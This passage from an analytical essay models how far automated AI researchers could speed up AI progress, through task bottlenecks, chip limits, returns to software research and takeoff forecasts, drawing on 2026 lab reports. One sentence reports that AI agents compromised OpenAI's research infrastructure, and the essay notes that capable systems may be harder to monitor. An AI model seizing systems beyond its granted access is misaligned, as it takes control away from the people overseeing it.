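| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law. When AI does half the tasks and is already ten times as productive at them, making it more productive adds very little, but giving it more tasks adds a lot.

These figures assume that the effort on the remaining tasks stays the same, but a laboratory could move people to them. If half the tasks no longer needed anyone, twice as many people could work on each of the others, and progress would quadruple. Jones's full model allows for such shifts within a fixed budget. About a third of research spending in the United States and similar countries goes on things other than labour, so Jones considers what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks that this third pays for. Progress would be 2.25 times as fast, compared with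 1.5 times if the money saved could not be moved to other tasks. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

A bottleneck is therefore most severe when more money and people can't relieve it. A company can move programmers to designing experiments, but the time saved on programming won't make a chemical reaction finish sooner.

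### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones thinks θ is about −1 in a typical field. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of fields of science and technology and found it negative in all of them. But they used differences between people on the same team, who differ far less in ability than a computer and a person do at arithmetic. The estimate may not hold when some tasks become a million times cheaper.

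History also suggests that bottlenecks are strong. By Jones's account, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while economy-wide productivity has only tripled. Statistical software can do an analysis in seconds that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics doesn't seem to have advanced ten times as fast since the software arrived. Jones admits that progress in economics is hard to measure.

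Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI research. Jones proposes varying the inputs to different tasks and observing how the result changes. An AI company could, for example, give some teams ten times as many coding agents, others ten times as many chips, and others both. If each helped little alone but both together helped a lot, the bottlenecks would be strong.

### What if AI could do every task?

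By definition, an automated AI researcher can do all the work a human researcher does, so it might seem to belong in the bottom row of the table, where progress has no limit.

Jones's full model shows how much the last few tasks matter. He starts with machines accounting for a third of research spending, sets θ to −1 and makes machines infinitely productive. If machines take over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, progress becomes four times as fast. If they take over half, it becomes nine times as fast, and if they take over 90%, it becomes 225 times as fast. At 99%, the same formula gives a factor of 22,500.

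Even if AI did every human task in research, it would still have to wait for processes that people don't carry out themselves, such as cells growing in biology or models training in AI. An automated AI researcher could write the code for a training run in a second and still have to wait three weeks for the hardware to finish the run.

Some of the model's other assumptions also fit AI research poorly. Jones treats AI's abilities as given, whereas the purpose of AI research is to improve them, so faster progress would feed back into the research. He also keeps the list of tasks fixed, although new tools can create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's comment that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the others. The multiples also describe only the first jump in speed, and some of that gain will fade if later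 discoveries are harder to make.

### Why software may differ from drugs

The same AI could have very different effects in different fields. To design a cancer drug, researchers may have to identify a mutation, learn what the affected protein does, find a compound that blocks it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold predicts the protein's shape, which helps with one of the early steps. If a drug took ten years to develop and eight of those years were spent on laboratory work and trials, instant thinking would save only two.

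A programmer can often test a change in seconds, on the same kind of computer used to write it. Jones therefore expects AI to have its biggest effects in fields where all the work is done on a computer, and gives software design and pure mathematics as examples of fields where superintelligence might multiply progress enormously.

AI research takes place on computers too, but some of its tests are slow and expensive. An engineer who finds a faster way to run an existing model can measure the gain within minutes. Someone with a new training method has to train a model with it, perhaps a large one, which makes the work closer to drug development. An automated workforce might therefore quickly make the improvements that are quick and inexpensive to test and then slow down, even if it never ran out of ideas.

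### More ideas or better ones?

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of science as a whole.

Multiplying the stages' productivities gives a much more optimistic answer than Jones's harmonic average. If AI makes three of the four stages ten times as productive and leaves the fourth unchanged, the product rises 1,000-fold, but the harmonic average only about threefold.

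The better formula depends on what AI improves. Imagine a laboratory that can run 100 tests a month. If AI gives it ten times as many ideas of the same quality, it still runs 100 tests and makes about as many discoveries as before. If AI instead gives it ideas that are ten times as likely to work, the same 100 tests produce ten times as many discoveries. This second kind of gain is limited, since a laboratory where one test in ten already succeeds can't raise its success rate more than tenfold.

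If AI speeds up the earlier stages more than testing, testing becomes the bottleneck and untested hypotheses pile up. Research can still speed up while this backlog grows. If a laboratory used to come up with 12 hypotheses a month and test 10, its backlog grew by two a month. If AI lets it come up with 24 and test 15, the backlog grows by nine a month, but the laboratory tests 50% more hypotheses than before. The backlog may also contain many weak ideas that AI made easy to write down.

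Picking the good ones takes what Agrawal and colleagues call judgement, the ability to see what matters in a situation. It includes weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. They expect people to keep an advantage in judgement where data are scarce, and assume it will stay hard for AI for about ten years.

That is an assumption of their model, not a finding, and they don't rule out AI eventually matching human judgement. OpenAI's October results in mathematics only partly test this assumption. OpenAI's model was very good at finding proofs, but people had already posed the problems and decided they were worth solving.

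### Where AI researchers stall today

Besides lacking judgement, AI agents make mistakes, which do more harm in research than in an exam. Jones points out that an exam adds up the correct answers, so 98% is an excellent score, but the other 2% can ruin a research project. If a project has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes all 50 without an error only 36% of the time. Agents that can catch their own mistakes could therefore take over many more tasks.

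OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results, which cover research tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
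| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents improved quickly, but the mix of tasks also changed over the period, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to give them.

Length explains only some of the failures. If a longer task were just two shorter ones in a row, and agents failed at random, they would have finished about 21% of the longer tasks in October (46% of 46%). They finished 35%, so agents are probably better suited to some tasks than others, whatever the length. The results by type of work support this. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

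A lack of knowledge might explain part of that gap. Inference code has to fit a company's own chips and systems, and an agent may have seen little text about them. But the code may simply be harder to get right, and the success rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

The agents also do better on benchmarks than in actual work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. Research tasks often lack both the clear instructions and scoring that benchmark tasks usually have.

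Even successful agents often need help. In an earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research at Google DeepMind but that people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

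### Has the whole process sped up?

Google's report also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. In November, however, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

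Both statements could be true. If the remaining improvements are getting harder to find, AI may contribute a great deal to each new model while the pace stays the same. The pace may also have picked up since Google made its assessment.

There is better evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

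In Jones's model, a doubling could mean that AI is almost perfect at half the tasks and useless at the rest, so making it better at the same tasks would add very little. It could also mean that AI makes every task twice as fast, so further improvements would still have their full effect. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the first possibility. But outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

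### Chips for experiments

OpenAI's September report describes computing power as another limit on progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The company's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since its records begin in January 2025. They had more agents helping them, but they also had more chips, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

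An episode that month suggests that chips were scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models soon made up for about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. That doesn't show how valuable those experiments were, since people tend to use an available chip even if they expect little from it.

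When the stock of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers also leaves fewer chips for their experiments. At the extremes, a developer could have millions of researchers and no chips to test their ideas on, or have all its chips busy with experiments that nobody had thought about carefully.

Small experiments use fewer chips, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and developers can run few large tests. If a full training run occupied a third of a developer's chips for three months, the developer could complete at most 12 in a year, and doing so would leave no chips to run the AI researchers.

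Better software partly loosens this limit. A method that halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality lets a developer run twice as many experiments at that quality. But researchers also want to test ideas on models as good as the newest ones. If the newest models use all the computation saved, the number of full-size tests stays the same.

### How far could judgement replace chips?

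A researcher with better judgement would need fewer experiments. Suppose a developer looked back at 1,000 past experiments and found that 50 of them would have been enough to produce every improvement it adopted. If all the experiments were the same size, a researcher who had known which 50 to run could have made the same progress with a twentieth of the chips. No real researcher could do that well, because some of the failures would have been necessary to find out which ideas worked. That saving is therefore an upper limit on what better judgement could have achieved.

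OpenAI's researchers still find their agents' judgement poor. The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they said the company's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

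So the gap in judgement may well be temporary. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which will make it harder to tell when the gap has closed.

The gap in choosing experiments could close more slowly than the gap in coding, because finding out whether a large experiment was a good choice may take weeks of computing. A shortage of chips would then slow research by limiting both the experiments AI researchers can run and what they can learn from them about which to choose. Records of past experiments would help, but they contain few results for experiments that people decided against.

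### What would still limit a perfect researcher?

If an AI researcher made no coding mistakes, drew the best possible conclusion from everything anyone had observed and always chose the most informative experiment, most of the failures in OpenAI's figures would disappear. People would also no longer need to rescue a task halfway through.

Even a perfect researcher would need experiments, because reasoning can't supply a fact that the existing evidence leaves open. It might use theory and old results to rule out most training methods, but if two remained equally likely to succeed, it would need chips and time to train a model and find out. Nobody knows how often AI research reaches that point. If existing results contain the answers to most questions and people have failed to work them out, this limit is a long way off.

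Some delays come from people's decisions rather than limits on the AI's abilities. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it put a two-week pause on one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. Even a perfect AI researcher would have to wait for such decisions at a cautious company, and more capable systems might need longer checks if they are harder to monitor. A company in a hurry could quickly remove these delays by changing its rules.

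The 88% figure for Google's code changes probably mixes these causes. A person may step in because the AI would otherwise have failed, or because the company wants someone to take responsibility for the change. Better models would reduce the first kind but not necessarily the second. Companies could make their figures much more useful for forecasting by recording why each person stepped in and whether the AI's version would have worked.

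## What does escaping the burden change in models of software-driven takeoff?

Scarce chips and cautious managers affect how fast automated researchers could work. Whether their progress would keep accelerating also depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Forecasters usually summarize this with r, the returns to software research. If the burden of knowledge has lowered r for human researchers but doesn't affect automated ones, forecasts based on human research underestimate how much progress would accelerate.

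### Why acceleration depends on r

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the same doubling makes it only 1.4 times as efficient.

It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling also lets the chips run twice as many researchers. The time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the time the previous one took, is therefore

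2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.71 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

The rows for 0.63 and 1.71 come from the two versions of Forethought's toy model, in which AI researchers write papers. When the value is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the amount of work to be done, so progress accelerates.

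If r is below 1, progress slows down, but it can still be fast for a while. Forethought supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. Leading AI systems have recently improved by very roughly that much each year from software, hardware and spending combined. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

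r can't stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. At that limit r would be zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the level of the first automated researchers, since humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible.

### How Forethought estimates r

To estimate r, researchers usually compare past growth rates, according to Epoch AI. If software has improved faster than research effort has grown, r is above 1. Forethought's main estimate comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2022, when training efficiency doubled about every nine months. An Epoch AI analysis measured research effort by the number of researchers and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

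Forethought also collected estimates from other areas:

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is very rough. Forethought divided the 28% annual improvement in the median type of algorithm on large problems by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which was around 7% a year. Language models matter most for automated research, but Forethought had only a preliminary internal analysis of them by Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high as in image recognition.

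These figures measure efficiency and leave out some other gains. They omit improvements that developers make after pretraining, such as better prompts and tools, and Forethought thinks that including these could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities could raise it by another factor of two. Forethought's best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stops growing. These adjustments are judgements, and they affect the estimate as much as the data do. In a separate piece, Forethought puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%.

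Forethought's main text doesn't mention the burden of knowledge. It comes closest when it cautions, about the image recognition estimate, that the average quality of researchers may have changed over the period.

The estimates also depend on what counts as software. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using public training recipes and public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12 (3.6 doublings of efficiency), and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (1.9 doublings).

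AI researchers could filter text and write new training material, but they might not be able to repeat all the gains from data. If they could repeat only the gains from better recipes, an r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.5. The experiments used far less computing power than a leading model does, so the split between gains from data and gains from recipes may be different for leading models.

### What if the number of chips stops growing?

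In the toy model, twice as many researchers do twice as much research. If they also need chips for experiments and have to share the same stock, they will do less than that. A common way for economists to include this is to make research effort proportional to

C^s × L^(1−s)

where C is the computing power available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and s is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, s should be close to the share of the research budget that goes on computing.

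If s is two thirds, doubling the number of researchers on the same chips raises research effort by only 26%, and the loop accelerates only if r × (1 − s) is above 1. With this correction, an r of 1.4 becomes 0.47, and even 2.4, the top of the range for image recognition, becomes 0.8.

The historical estimates may need a further correction, because computing power grew while researchers were making discoveries. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power doubled twice each time the number of researchers doubled. With s at two thirds, research effort would have doubled about 1.7 times, not once. If software doubled 1.4 times over the same period, r would be 0.84 rather than 1.4, even before the stock of chips stopped growing.

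However, better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, research compute would in effect grow as fast as the number of researchers, and the first correction would disappear. With r at 1.4 and s at two thirds, the loop would accelerate if each doubling let the chips run at least 50% more useful experiments.

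Whether that happens depends on how large the experiments have to be. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might therefore learn most of what they need from small experiments. They could also catch mistakes before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. But Forethought also argues that past increases in computing power made discoveries easier, because each one opened up a new scale at which nobody had yet looked for better methods. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would lose this source of easy discoveries.

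The time it takes to train new models could also delay the loop. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain shortens a two-month run to 20 days and still leaves a tenfold gain to improve the model.

The formula also assumes that researchers can always partly make up for a shortage of chips. If they can't, a fixed supply of chips limits research effort, and r hardly matters once the workforce reaches that limit. If researchers can replace chips more easily than the formula assumes, the fixed supply matters much less. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to measure how easily researchers can replace chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of their model and got conflicting results, so the question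 remains open.

None of this concerns how much researchers know. But the correction for chips could divide r by three, so the burden of knowledge would have to be very large to matter as much.

### What if other industries join the loop?

A software-driven takeoff assumes a fixed stock of chips, but AI could help design better chips and pay for more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens this technological feedback loop and also an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

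An invented example shows why the combination matters. Suppose r for software is 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2.4 times as much research as the last but only doubles the workforce, so progress slows. Suppose instead that each software doubling also leads to 30% more computing power, because AI researchers have improved the chips or earned the money to buy more. The workforce then grows 2.6-fold with each software doubling, so each doubling takes about 8% less time than the last.

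In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all of software research and 5% of other sectors. This leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth heads towards infinity at a finite date. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. That fits Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks, in which having AI do additional tasks helps more than making it better at the ones it already does.

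The abstract attributes the slowdown to diminishing returns to ideas and doesn't mention the burden. Yet the burden could matter more in this model than in one with software alone. Chip design and drug research are older fields than deep learning, so people there may lose more by knowing only a small part of what is relevant. If AI researchers escaped the burden, their advantage over people would then be bigger in other sectors than in software. In the six-year simulation, however, people still do most of the work in those other sectors.

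### Houlden's inference

In *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, Charlie Harrison credits Tom Houlden with the idea that forecasts may understate AI's effects if they treat AI as a substitute for a human researcher, because AI would escape the human burden of knowledge. This is apparently the Thomas Houlden who worked on the network model with Davidson. Harrison is unsure of having "parsed it right" and doesn't express the idea mathematically.

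Jones's growth formula offers a way to do this. Jones built it for a whole economy of human researchers, so applying it to AI is only an illustration. Let X now stand for software efficiency. In the model, the growth rate of X is proportional to

L^(1−σ) × X^(χ − 1 − B)

As before, L is the number of researchers, σ measures duplication, and χ is the help or hindrance from existing technology. B is the whole burden term, β(δ − 1/ε). The −1 appears because each idea adds a fixed amount, not a fixed percentage.

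With full automation on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to X. Replacing L with X makes the growth rate proportional to

X^((1 − σ) − (1 − χ + B))

Growth accelerates if this exponent is positive, which means that 1 − σ is larger than 1 − χ + B. Dividing one by the other gives

r = (1 − σ) / (1 − χ + B)

Forecasters estimate this same ratio from human data, where it equals the growth of software divided by the growth in the number of researchers. B is in the denominator, so a heavier burden means a lower r. If machines have no burden, their r is (1 − σ) / (1 − χ), which is higher than the human figure.

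The table uses invented values. The last column accounts for duplication, so the changes in speed are smaller than the simple rule at the start of this section suggests.

| Researchers | σ | χ | B | r | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, or AI with the same burden | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| AI without the burden | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
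| AI without the burden but with more duplication | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.07 |

With these values, a forecaster who applied the human r of 0.78 to AI would predict that progress slows down. Removing the burden changes the prediction to acceleration, which illustrates Houlden's inference with numbers.

The last row shows how easily duplication among similar copies could cancel the gain. In this example, AI progress accelerates only if σ is below 0.4. A limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, as in Trammell's model, could prevent acceleration even if r were above 1.

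### Is the burden large enough to matter?

The example depends on B being large. With B at 0.3, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the average person's output by 19%. If efficiency doubles every six months, people lose about a third of their output every year because they know a shrinking share of their field. AI researchers would surely have noticed a loss that large, which suggests that B is smaller.

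The growth of AI teams suggests a much smaller number. If narrower expertise explains between a quarter and all of that growth, people lose between about 0.4% and 3% of their output with each doubling, which makes B between about 0.005 and 0.04. If r for human researchers is 1.4 and σ is 0.3, removing the burden would raise r to between 1.41 and 1.52.

Escaping the burden would seldom change the forecast. With B at 0.04, it would turn a slowdown into an acceleration only if the human r were between about 0.95 and 1. With the faster growth of company teams, the lower bound might be 0.89. Both ranges are narrow compared with the range of 0.8 to 2.4 for image recognition alone.

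B may have been even smaller in the data behind that range, which cover only ten years and begin in 2012, when AlexNet made much of the earlier work on image recognition obsolete. Researchers could reach the new frontier quickly, and the knowledge they needed had little time to accumulate. Linear programming and computer chess have much longer histories, so the burden is more likely to have affected the estimates for those fields, but these estimates are less informative about modern AI.

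A fall in researchers' average ability could hide more. Suppose the number of researchers in a field grew eightfold and their average ability fell by a fifth as less talented people joined. Effort would then have grown only 6.4-fold, and an apparent r of 1.4 should have been almost 1.6. Like the burden, this would lead forecasters to underestimate automated researchers.

Machines might have a burden of their own. If models needed more and more training to keep up with the frontier, developers would have fewer chips left to run AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency added only 90% more researchers instead of 100%, r would have to be above 1.08, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. That would be enough to cancel the benefit of escaping the human burden, even with B at 0.04.

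Wide knowledge could still give AI a big advantage when research is automated. If today's AI teams are as large as they are only because each member's knowledge is narrow, someone who knew the entire field might have ideas about 2.4 times as often. But that advantage would speed up research once without raising r, because each further doubling would still get harder at the same rate.

A one-off gain can matter a great deal even if progress then slows. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. If AI researchers had ideas 2.4 times as often, the first doubling would take 12 or 13 days, and efficiency would double about eight times in the first year instead of about five and a half. Progress would still slow, but by the end of that year the software would be more than five times as efficient as it would have been without the gain.

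So Houlden's inference is right about the direction of the error in r, but the error is probably small. The one-off gain matters more for how suddenly AI would improve in the first months, while duplication and chips matter more for whether the improvement would keep accelerating.

### What can the speed-up of 2026 reveal about r?

AI already does part of the research at leading companies. If r is well above 1 and AI contributes a growing share of the effort, progress should be speeding up. Several companies have released figures that seem relevant to this.

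The most striking figures come from OpenAI's chief scientist, who published them even though they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the best guide to AI progress is how well models predict text after pretraining. This is usually measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next token, so lower is better.

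*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines to the models' loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

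This doesn't mean that research became seven times as productive, or that r is 7. To get from the loss in OpenAI's chart to r, a forecaster has to work out how much computing power the improvement was worth, remove the part that came from using more chips, and divide the rest by the growth in research effort.

An invented example shows how much the missing steps matter. Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 each time a developer uses ten times as much computing power with the same software. A fall of 0.156 is then equivalent to a 36-fold increase in computing power, or 5.2 doublings. If the developer used four times as much computing power, two of those doublings came from computing power and the other 3.2 from software. If cumulative research effort doubled once that year, r was 3.2. If AI assistance made cumulative research effort grow eightfold, or three doublings, r was only about 1.1.

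Opinions differ on how much of the acceleration in AI research came from chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, who thinks that gains in computing efficiency account for a very large part of it. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved its problems, it could have moved quickly through several larger training runs that had been delayed.

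gw also notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Suppose researchers made a steady stream of discoveries in 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI put them all into one model. The chart would show slow progress and then a sudden improvement, although the research had never changed speed. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". It is a good one, because it explains the timing without any help from AI researchers.

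Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability measures don't show the break in OpenAI's loss data. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

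Other measures sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves, including straight lines and curves that steepen over time, predicted data not used to fit them. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) breaks down one of Epoch AI's measures by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't roughly double until late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, but the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to explain OpenAI's. The blogger suspects that both companies gained from the same kind of reasoning training, and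 that Anthropic did so later.

METR, by contrast, tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. The cause matters for r because if AI assistance caused the speed-up, better assistants should speed up research again, whereas a new training method may bring no further acceleration until someone finds another. So far, progress at each company looks roughly linear before and after a single change of pace. A strong feedback loop would make the curve bend upwards continuously, though there are too few models to rule out a gentle bend. People also still do much of the research, so the loop would be weaker than under full automation.

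Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements, reporting no significant speed-up while Koray Kavukcuoglu spoke of recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) explains in a July note that people use this term in different ways. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, and others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Kavukcuoglu may have meant only the weaker kind, which can occur with any r above zero.

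If both statements are right, they point to a lower r than either would alone. Suppose software efficiency doubles twice a year, and human researchers without AI would double cumulative research effort 1.5 times a year. Counting only their work gives an r of 1.33. If AI assistance raised the rate to 2.5 doublings of effort a year and software still improved at the same pace, r would be 0.8. The more AI adds to research effort without speeding up software progress, the lower r must be. This calculation assumes that Google had enough chips to test the additional ideas. A shortage of chips could also have kept the pace steady.

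In its note, METR says the most uncertain part of its models is how better AI affects the rate of algorithmic progress. It lists many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and of chips for experiments, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. It therefore can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and it wants companies to release more data.

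The most useful figures for estimating r would be yearly gains in software efficiency on a fixed amount of hardware, along with the human hours, AI work and computing power used to produce them. As AI does more of the research, they would increasingly measure the returns to AI's own work. Forecasters would then no longer need to guess how much of the human slowdown came from the burden of knowledge.
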